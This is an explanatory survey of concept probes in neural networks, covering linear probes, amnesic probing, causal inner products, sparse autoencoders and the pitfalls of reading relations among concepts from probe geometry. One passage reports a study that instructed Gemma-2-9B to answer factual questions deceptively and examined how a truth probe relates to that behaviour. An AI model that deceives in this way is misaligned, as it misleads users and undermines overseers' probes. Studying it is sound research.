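# Independent concept probes and joint models of relations among concepts in neural networks

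## What does a concept probe measure, and what does it leave out?

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each position in the input (roughly each word, in a language model). In a mid-sized language model, an activation holds a few thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name. A concept probe is a small classifier that takes the whole activation as input and predicts one human-labelled variable, called the concept, such as whether a review is positive, which tense a verb has, or which continent a city lies on.

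*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes probes as among the most widely used tools for studying the inside of networks. Researchers usually train probes one concept at a time, but concepts can be related. A city determines its country, and the country mostly determines the continent. Similarly, some genres get more favorable reviews than others. Some newer methods therefore model several concepts jointly, and how much they add depends on what separate probes already reveal.

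### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher freezes a trained network, runs labelled examples through it, records the activation h at one layer, and fits a classifier from h to the label. The usual choice is a linear one. For a yes-or-no concept A it is logistic regression:

P(A | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation h, w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant offset. The sigmoid function turns w·h + b into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. Because the probability rises fastest when h moves along w, researchers often take w as the concept's direction in activation space.

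In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and then fitted a probe for "snake" at successive layers, using 4,374 training images, half of them with snakes. The probe's accuracy rose with depth. A second probe, for images in which fine detail gives way to coarse detail, was most accurate in the intermediate layers and less accurate in later ones. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how well a linear boundary in one layer's activations separates the labelled examples.

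Some of a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the network represents, since a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise a label for each word. The standard check is to train a second probe on a control task, in which every word type gets a random label. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtract the control probe's score from the concept probe's score and count only the difference as evidence of the concept.

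Even after that correction, P(A | h) estimates how often activations like h have the label A in the probe's training data. Training on different data can produce a different w, and a probe may rely on features that happen to correlate with its concept.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually justify using a weighted sum by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses the activation as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the vector for concept Cᵢ and C₁ to Cₙ are the concepts present in the input. If the vectors point in sufficiently different directions, a suitable weight vector w can respond to one of them and ignore the others.

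The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. Almost nothing could refute the weak form. Lee and colleagues would therefore replace the general hypothesis with claims that each cover one concept in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

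A probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined, as in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but relative to the player about to move instead of by color.

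### Readable information and used information

A network can encode information that its later layers don't use. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation, where the input leads to an activation from which a concept can be read, and using it, where that activation leads to an output that depends on the concept. Probe accuracy is evidence only of formation. Evidence of use requires an intervention, in which the researcher sets part of the activation to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream.

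In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased information about a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear classifier for the property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing fine-grained parts of speech reduced that accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word-prediction accuracy.

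The part-of-speech erasure removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random ones already brought accuracy down to 56%, so only the rest of the drop can be attributed to parts of speech or whatever correlates with them. The null result for phrases applies to the end of the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. More generally, Barez and colleagues caution that a network may still use erased information even if its behaviour doesn't change, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

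A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count simple shapes. They then copied the activations at an object's location from one image into the network's run on another image with a different count. In the middle layers, copying these activations flipped the answer, even though a probe read the count from them much less accurately than in the final layers. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying had no effect on the answer. The experiment is small (one network, 20 image pairs), but it is enough to show that a weak probe result doesn't prove that the information is irrelevant.

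*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports about the same probing accuracy for a property whether or not the network's task required it. Wang and colleagues followed twelve concepts through the training of two open language models, the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. Probes mostly got better at reading the concepts and then levelled off. But the training objective often acted most strongly on the directions that encode a concept early in training, then less strongly, and in some cases more strongly again later.

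### Four relations among concepts

All of this concerns one concept. Two concepts can be related in at least four ways: through correlation between their labels in the data, the probabilities the network assigns to their combinations for a single input, the geometry of their directions, and causal dependence inside the network's computation. A method can detect one of these relations and miss the other three.

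Correlation in the data is the simplest. Take a collection of texts and two concepts, positive sentiment and science as the topic, each true of exactly half the texts. These marginal frequencies are compatible with quite different joint tables:

| Share of texts | Positive, science | Positive, not science | Negative, science | Negative, not science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
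| Correlated concepts | .45 | .05 | .05 | .45 |

Suppose that a network encodes both concepts clearly and that each probe is perfect. Each probe then scores 100% on both collections, although in the second, knowing the topic lets one guess the sentiment correctly nine times in ten. A researcher can run both probes on every text and tabulate the pairs of answers, but with perfect probes this only recovers the table, which describes the texts and was already available from the labels. It does not show whether the network uses the correlation.

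Researchers use a network's "belief" to mean the probability distribution over possible states of affairs that its activation encodes for a single input. For example, an ambiguous opening sentence might be equally likely to come from an enthusiastic piece of science writing or a hostile review of a fantasy novel, with nothing else plausible. The joint belief then puts .5 on "positive and science", .5 on "negative and fantasy", and zero on the two mixed cases. The sentiment probe gives .5 for positive and the topic probe gives .5 for science, and both are exactly right. Someone who has only these two numbers would naturally multiply them, which gives .25 for each of the four combinations and so puts half of the probability on cases that the network has ruled out. If the next sentence shows that the text is about science, the joint belief makes positive sentiment certain, while the product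 leaves it at .5.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, hold beliefs of this kind. They trained the networks on token sequences generated by five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. A full joint belief over the five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. Separate beliefs lose no information when the processes are independent, and in that case the trained networks used them, with 11 dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation in their activations.

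Shai and colleagues then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random one about none. Because an observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, the correct beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses that information. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. Where the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions and recovered the correlations. Separate probes would therefore have missed little early in training but more by the end. These results come from synthetic data, and Shai and colleagues say only that they plausibly extend to large models.

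### Angles between directions

An easy way to look for relations among concepts is to compare the weight vectors of their separate probes, which requires no further training. Researchers usually report the angle between two vectors as its cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. A large cosine seems to indicate that two concepts are related, and a cosine of zero that they are independent.

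Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show why this is unsafe. A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product λ·γ, where λ is a vector for the context and γ is a vector for the word. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, the products and therefore the predictions stay the same, but the angles among the word vectors can change. Training constrains only the predictions, so it does not determine a unique set of angles.

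To fix this, they choose a measure of angle under which "causally separable" concepts, those that can vary freely of each other, are perpendicular. English versus French and male versus female are separable, since king, queen, roi and reine all exist, but English versus French and English versus Russian are not. Separability is deliberately different from correlation in the data. Language and gender would still be separable even if the French texts in some collection were mostly about men. Lee and colleagues object that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also object that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence of anything.

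Researchers must also choose which vector represents a concept. In a test on medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared probe weights with directions built by contrasting groups of examples. The two differed in geometry but classified about equally well, scoring 51.2% and 51.5% on a three-way task. If different directions work equally well for a concept, its angle to a second concept depends partly on which direction the researcher chooses.

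### Causes, interventions and steering

A structural causal model represents causal dependence among a set of named variables. Each variable has a rule that computes its value from its direct causes, possibly with an element of chance. In the accompanying graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value, then computing the variables downstream with the remaining rules.

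Here is one such model for the correlated collection of texts:

positive sentiment ← source of the text → science topic

Half the texts come from a science magazine with mostly positive reviewers and half from a fantasy forum with mostly negative ones, and each concept independently matches its source about 94.7% of the time. The two concepts then agree in 90% of texts, which reproduces the .45/.05/.05/.45 table. A reader who *sees* that a text is about science should raise the probability of positive sentiment from .5 to .9. An editor who *makes* a text about science, whatever its source, leaves the probability at .5, because topic does not affect sentiment in this model. In a different model, topic affects sentiment directly and the two agree 90% of the time. This model yields the same table, but the editor's change raises the probability to .9. More observations of the same kind would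 not distinguish the two models, but intervening on the topic would.

The graph above describes the world that produced the texts. A network also has a causal structure, since each layer's activations depend on the layers before, but it need not follow the same arrows. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, describe this as the difference between causality behind the data and causality within the model. They trained transformers of about 4,000 parameters on sequences from a common-cause graph of this shape. The activations came to carry a running total of the evidence about the hidden cause, and altering that total shifted the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. The two structures matched to a fair degree in this toy case, but Mohammadpour and Franke had to intervene on the network to establish that.

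Interventions on a network are at least easy to carry out, because a researcher can overwrite any activation exactly, for instance with values from another input (an interchange intervention). Steering is the simplest kind. It adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and v may be a probe's weight vector or the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. If the output changes as intended, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that the effect may not carry over to other inputs, and that one push can move several features at once. Ideally the directions of different concepts would be orthogonal, so that changing one left the rest alone, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that orthogonality is rarely perfect in practice.

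Steering can also mislead when a second probe is used to measure its effect. Suppose that v is a direction meant to make a text more positive and that a topic probe has weights u. Adding αv to the activation changes the topic probe's weighted sum by α(u·v), whether or not sentiment affects topic anywhere in the network's later layers. Testing for that effect requires examining the computation in those layers or the network's output.

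### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering directions mostly start from a concept that somebody chose and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a second network with two parts: an encoder that turns h into a much longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds h as a sum of fixed feature directions weighted by those values. Training minimises

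‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

in which D(z) is the rebuilt activation, the first term penalises error, and the second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Nothing guarantees that a feature will match a human concept.

SAEs make it possible to break a probe down into individual features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. They had instructed the model to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, first by alignment with the probe's weight vector and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common. This overlap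 is well above the two or three features expected by chance, but it is only 11% of each top 200.

The difference between the lists mattered for the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped about 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's own reading nearly five times as far as removing the shared features did. Selecting features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6%, so the probe did hold useful information about the model's behaviour, though its weights alone were a poor guide to it.

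## What can separate probes show about relations among concepts?

Researchers can compare separately trained probes by measuring the angle between their weight vectors, running one concept's probe on examples labelled for another, or measuring how much the two concepts' subspaces overlap. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework for testing whether language models encode related grammatical categories jointly. They found evidence that related parts of speech share an encoding, and that parts of speech and related syntactic relations do too. The same patterns held across languages in multilingual models.

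Later studies measure relations like these. The results depend heavily on how the researcher estimates each direction and what they compare the angle between directions with.

### Why raw cosines mislead

Consider a network whose activations hold just two numbers. Switching concept A from "no" to "yes" moves the average activation by (1, 0), and switching concept B moves it by (0, 1). These class-mean differences are perpendicular. Suppose that, within each class, activations scatter around their average with covariance

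Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]],

so that each number has variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.5. If the scatter is Gaussian and the same in both classes, the best linear probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the class-mean difference. Here Σ⁻¹ is proportional to [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], which gives

w_A ∝ (1, −0.5) and w_B ∝ (−0.5, 1).

The inner product of these two vectors is −1 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is −1/1.25 = −0.8.

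The average of the second number doesn't change with A, but that number shares noise with the first. Subtracting half of it from the first number lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.75 and leaves the signal for A intact. Probe A therefore puts a negative weight on the number that carries B, and probe B does the reverse. The cosine of −0.8 between the probes reflects only how each one filters out noise, though someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the network treats A and B as near-opposites. The correlation between the two probes' scores within a class is −0.5, so the same pair of concepts can yield 0, −0.5 or −0.8, depending on what the researcher compares.

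### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues replace the ordinary inner product with one that takes covariance into account. For two concept directions a and b in the space of word vectors, their causal inner product is

⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors γ over the whole vocabulary, with each word counted once. Training leaves the coordinates of the word vectors arbitrary, but a linear change of coordinates alters the covariance in a way that exactly cancels the change in a and b. The causal inner product therefore stays the same, while the ordinary cosine does not.

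To derive the formula, Park and colleagues assume that some inner product makes all causally separable concepts (those that can vary independently of each other) perpendicular, and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, which would take thousands. They also assume that scores on any two separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They do not assume this for running text, where separable concepts may well be correlated. These assumptions still leave one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1, and say they have no principle for preferring that choice.

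They tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. They computed each concept's direction by averaging the differences between word vectors in pairs such as king and queen. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did contrasts between languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every language contrast except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

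In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to clearly related concepts. They used translated words to estimate a direction for each of the 28 possible pairs of four Germanic and four Romance languages, in each of three language models. Most directions whose pairs had no language in common were nearly perpendicular. They acknowledge that rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce this result by itself in a space of thousands of dimensions, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which followed known similarities between languages.

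They describe contrasts such as Italian–Portuguese and French–Spanish as causally separable, but this doesn't fit Park and colleagues' definition. A word that is Italian is already neither French nor Spanish, so the two contrasts cannot vary freely. The near-perpendicular angles have a simpler geometric reading. Marinov and colleagues found that the languages of each family sit roughly at the corners of a simplex, which for four languages is a tetrahedron, and opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular. More generally, if a, b, c and d are the positions of Italian, Portuguese, French and Spanish, then

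(a − b)·(c − d) = ½(|a − d|² + |b − c|² − |a − c|² − |b − d|²).

The product is positive if Italian is close to French and Portuguese is close to Spanish, relative to the crossed pairing. It is zero if all four are equally far apart, so a near-zero value is not evidence that the languages are independent.

### A shared component among moral concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used ordinary cosines, but with controls. The study trained a separate probe on OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, for each of the six categories in Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on 16 test sentences in at least one layer, so accuracy could not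 be used to determine how the six concepts relate.

The weight vectors were more informative. In layer 7, all fifteen cosines were positive, from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. To find out whether any six probes would look like this, Reblitz-Richardson built comparison sets from non-moral concepts:

| Six probes | Neutral examples | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number, topic | Matched separately to each concept | 0.013 |
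| Moral foundations | Matched separately to each concept | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts | One set of 40, shared by all six | 0.53 |

The moral directions had a mean cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the matched control, which is good evidence that they have something in common. The matched control is needed because sharing the neutral sentences was enough to give non-moral concepts a mean cosine twice as high as the moral one. Training seems to create this shared component, since the mean cosine was 0.06 in the untrained network, 0.34 after 5,000 training steps and 0.29 after 36,000.

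The direction that the moral concepts share may reflect emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the study lacks a set of emotional but non-moral concepts. The non-moral set included sentiment, but a single emotional concept cannot show whether several emotional concepts share a direction.

The size of the cosine also depends on the estimator. In the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.22 using probe weights and 0.41 using differences between class averages. The choice of examples may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from a published set of moral vignettes. For each foundation, the cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.07 to 0.21, lower than the mean of about 0.41 between directions for different foundations in the original dataset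 under the same estimator. Part of this gap must be noise, as there were only five vignettes per foundation, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into small differences between individual cosines.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The study found no sign of these groups, though its test was very weak. Six concepts divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have given a p-value of 0.10.

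### Testing one probe on another concept's labels

A more direct check is to run the probe for A on examples labelled for B. Park and colleagues found that their French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while their male–female direction did not predict the language. In Qwen3-4B, Marinov and colleagues found that the Italian–Portuguese direction, estimated without French or Spanish, partly separated passages in those two languages, while the German–English direction mostly did not separate them.

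Transfer of this kind shows that a probe responds to a second concept, but not that the network's own directions for the two concepts overlap. In the two-number example, switching B from "no" to "yes" changes probe A's score by w_A·δ_B = −0.5. With equally common classes and a threshold midway between the class averages, probe A labels A correctly about 72% of the time and B about 39%. Flipping its answers would give 61% on B, well above chance, even though the class-mean differences for A and B are perpendicular.

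Correlated test labels can also create apparent transfer. In the collection of texts where the labels for positive sentiment and science agree 90% of the time, a perfect sentiment probe scores 90% as a topic probe. A fair test needs examples in which B varies while A stays fixed, or at least examples in which A and B are uncorrelated.

A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and either may fail on new text. Reblitz-Richardson tested the moral probes, which had been trained on plain statements, on short narratives about moral dilemmas. The authority and loyalty probes classified these at close to chance. Yet for every foundation, the probe's direction scored the moral text higher than its neutral counterpart in over 95% of pairs. The narratives had shifted all the scores, so the old threshold no longer fell between the two classes.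 Accuracy alone would not show that the directions still ranked most pairs correctly.

### Comparing subspaces

Some concepts need more than one direction, and some combine other concepts. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as care against authority. He then measured how much of each dilemma direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions of its two foundations, using the squared length of its projection onto that plane. This value is 1 if the dilemma direction lies entirely within the plane. Averaged over the dilemmas, each at its best layer, it was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations.

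Dilemmas therefore draw on their component foundations, but only slightly. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral tension, but the evidence does not establish this. The dilemmas were narratives and the single-foundation examples were statements, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this difference in style accounts for much of the remainder. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs. A direction was counted as stable if resampling the data gave a cosine above 0.7 with the original, but at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

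Hierarchies, such as city, country and continent, are a harder case because each level entails the next. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied them in four language models and five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they used a linear map to approximate the network's computation from the activation for "Osaka" to a later activation for "Japan", fitting a separate map for each step of the hierarchy in each domain. They inverted each map to get a direction for every parent, such as "part of Japan", and predicted a city's parent by choosing the direction that had the largest inner product with the city's activation. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

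In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the correct parent for 52% to 93% of test cases, depending on the domain. But separate maps can each be fairly accurate and still give answers that together violate the hierarchy. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at the level of countries and in Eastern Asia at the level of regions, which cannot both be true. They also assigned the dolphin to the cetaceans and then to the fish.

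To compare domains, Sakata and colleagues took the r most important input directions of each map, as the columns of a matrix V, and computed

overlap(A, B) = (1/r) ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖²_F,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces of 200 dimensions in a space of 4,000 would average 0.05. Hierarchical information was concentrated in about 150 to 250 dimensions, and the overlap fell consistently from one domain to another.

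A map fitted on one domain often identified parents fairly well in another. But when Sakata and colleagues used the map's directions to change the model's prediction, for instance from one country to another, success dropped sharply outside the original domain, in some cases almost to zero. High transfer accuracy alone would have suggested that hierarchies share one mechanism, but the interventions are evidence against this.

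Sakata and colleagues nonetheless argue that the domains' hierarchies have a similar structure within these different subspaces. They compared the shapes of the clouds of parent directions using a topological distance, which averaged 1.88 between hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. This comparison is less convincing than the rest because the parent directions had gone through the inverted map and been averaged, while the nouns were raw activations. Some of the difference may therefore come from the processing.

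### Orthogonality and new combinations

A network may give different concepts perpendicular directions because it needs to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) derive this explanation in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They consider a fixed network, images described by k yes-or-no concepts, and one linear probe per concept, trained on some of the combinations. They require that the probes classify all 2ᵏ combinations correctly, and that training on a different permitted set of combinations does not change any predicted probability.

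If gradient descent trains the probes with the usual logistic loss, these requirements force the activation for a combination c to be a sum with one vector per concept,

z_c = u₁,c₁ + u₂,c₂ + … + u_k,c_k,

and force the difference uᵢ,₁ − uᵢ,₀ for each concept to be perpendicular to the difference for every other. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data converges towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on ordinary distances between activations, which is why ordinary angles matter here even though Park and colleagues show them to be arbitrary for a language model's word vectors.

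The requirement that probabilities stay unchanged is very strong. If the directions were slightly tilted, the probes could still classify every combination correctly, but their probabilities would vary with the training set. The training sets must also be either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations or all sets made of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. The theory assigns one activation to each combination, so it leaves out the correlated noise that tilted the probe weights in the two-number example.

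Real networks only partly meet these conditions. Uselis and colleagues examined the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models on three datasets with controlled combinations of concepts such as shape, size and color. Sums of per-concept vectors explained 40–60% of the variance in the part of the activations that the probes read, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions of different concepts was 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose activations were better explained by these sums also classified unseen combinations more accurately, although better training could improve both without one causing the other.

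These datasets deliberately cross every concept with every other, so they show how networks represent concepts that can vary independently. They provide little evidence about concepts that entail each other, such as country and continent.

### When the procedure creates the orthogonality

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, draw a stronger conclusion about orthogonality than their method allows. They mainly trace which features inside a language model raise a probe's score. They fitted directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They then describe applying Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes directions orthogonal by removing from each one its components along those before it. Afterwards, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions was 0.069. Palit and colleagues say this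 confirms that orthogonality is a property of the model's geometry and not an artefact of post-processing.

For two directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, the procedure replaces v₂ with

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₁·v₂)v₁.

The inner product of v₁ with the new vector from Gram–Schmidt is v₁·v₂ − v₁·v₂ = 0, whether the original cosine was 0.05 or 0.95. Even two nearly identical toxicity probes would become perpendicular. We therefore can't tell from the cosines after Gram–Schmidt whether the model's directions were originally orthogonal, and Palit and colleagues don't report the cosines from before.

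The figure of 0.069 is puzzling, because exact Gram–Schmidt would leave only rounding error. An appendix describes another correction, which multiplies each class-mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This is the formula from the two-number example, where it changed a cosine of 0 into −0.8. If the 0.069 comes from directions corrected this way, it still doesn't measure the original angles. According to the appendix, Palit and colleagues used the uncorrected mean differences to trace features, so their tracing results don't depend on the claim about orthogonality.

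They offer separate evidence that truthfulness and reasoning rely on different features. Of the features that contributed to either score, fewer than 7% contributed to both, even at the best-matched layers. But they also found low overlap between prompts for the same concept, so the figure is not clear evidence of a difference between the two concepts.

Gram–Schmidt can show whether a concept remains readable after the directions of other concepts are removed. If the corrected direction v₂′ still predicts truthfulness on new examples, then some information about truthfulness lies outside the removed directions. The order of the concepts affects the result, because the first concept keeps everything it shares with the rest. To learn whether the model itself represents the concepts separately, one would need to compare the cosines between the uncorrected directions with those between repeated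 estimates of one concept, and with those between unrelated concepts whose probes were built in the same way.

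## Why does a probe for one concept pick up another?

In the two-number example, probe A put weight on the number that carried B because the two numbers shared noise. Correlation between concepts is another cause. Barez and colleagues point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe may partly detect frequency. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature already classifies every example correctly.

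### The max-margin lemma

Kumar and colleagues chose conditions that should favour a clean probe, one that uses only the concept's own features. The activation has two separate parts, z = [z_m, z_p], where z_p changes with the concept and z_m holds the features of some other task. The network stays frozen, the activations are centred on zero, and a linear boundary in z_p alone can separate the two classes. Training finds the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Unregularised logistic regression tends towards the same boundary.

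The margin points are the examples nearest the best clean probe's boundary. By the lemma, if some direction in z_m separates these points by their concept label, the max-margin probe has a nonzero weight on z_m.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly. Let w be its weights, scaled so that the margin points score 1 or −1, and let ε be a unit vector in z_m that separates those points. For α between 0 and 1, the tilted probe is

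c_α(z) = α(w·z_p) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(ε·z_m).

The tilted probe's weight vector has the same length for every α, so we can compare margins by comparing scores. If α = cos θ for a small angle θ, each margin point loses about θ²/2 from the first term and gains an amount proportional to θ from the second. The gain exceeds the loss when θ is small enough. The remaining examples started further from the boundary, and a small tilt does not bring them inside the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one.

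Four points are enough to show the effect. In each pair, the first number is the other feature and the second is the concept feature:

| Activation | Label | Clean probe (0, 1) | Slanted probe (1, 1)/√2 | After removing the slanted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | + | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | − | −1 | −1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | − | −3 | −1.41 | (2, −2) |

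Both probes classify all four points correctly. The clean probe has a margin of 1 and the slanted probe has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible for these points, so training produces the slanted probe. The slanted probe weights the two features equally, although the other feature doesn't help predict the label over the whole set because it equals 1 for one positive and one negative example. The other feature separates the labels only at the clean probe's margin points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which is all the lemma requires.

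### Projecting the direction out

A slanted probe does more harm when researchers use it to remove a concept. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing removes concepts with iterative null-space projection (INLP). Each round fits a new linear probe with a weight vector u of length 1 and replaces every activation h with h − (u·h)u.

The last column of the table shows the result of the first round. The concept is still detectable, because (−2, 2) and (2, −2) differ in the second number. The other feature is damaged, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both became (0, 0). The first number is now always the negative of the second, so a classifier that read only the other feature would start to respond to the concept. A second round would remove the direction (−1, 1)/√2 and leave every activation at (0, 0).

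Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. The first projection either mixes the two parts of the activation or damages z_m alone. Later projections cannot repair this, and enough rounds can reduce the activation to zero. A classifier that never used the concept can therefore get worse after the concept is "removed", and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used it. Elazar and colleagues' comparison with random directions helps rule out general damage, but not the damage that a slanted probe does to the correlated feature.

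### Classifiers that never used the concept

To test this without the lemma's assumptions, Kumar and colleagues used four datasets, each with a main task and a concept to remove:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
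| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

They measured correlation by κ, the share of examples on which the two yes-or-no labels agree. It runs from 0.5 for no correlation to 1 for perfect correlation, and the earlier collection of science and fantasy texts has κ = 0.9. They trained each main classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the main label. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its activations.

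A precise removal method would have left these classifiers' accuracy unchanged. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to 50% at every level of κ, and faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI it fell to chance at every κ above 0.5, and on the two Twitter datasets it ended below 60%. Stopping the removal when performance on the main task starts to drop, a common safeguard, did not help. On synthetic text with κ = 0.8, the classifier at that stopping point responded more strongly to sentence length than it had before the removal.

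On real text, researchers usually can't change the concept and watch the classifier respond. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a spuriousness score based on the minority group, the examples in which the usual correlation between the two labels fails:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority)|.

Here Acc_f is the accuracy of the classifier under test, and Acc_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the correlation. If these are 60% and 80%, ψ is 0.25. Swapping the two labels gives a score for probes. During the early rounds of INLP on synthetic text, the probe's score rose to almost 1.

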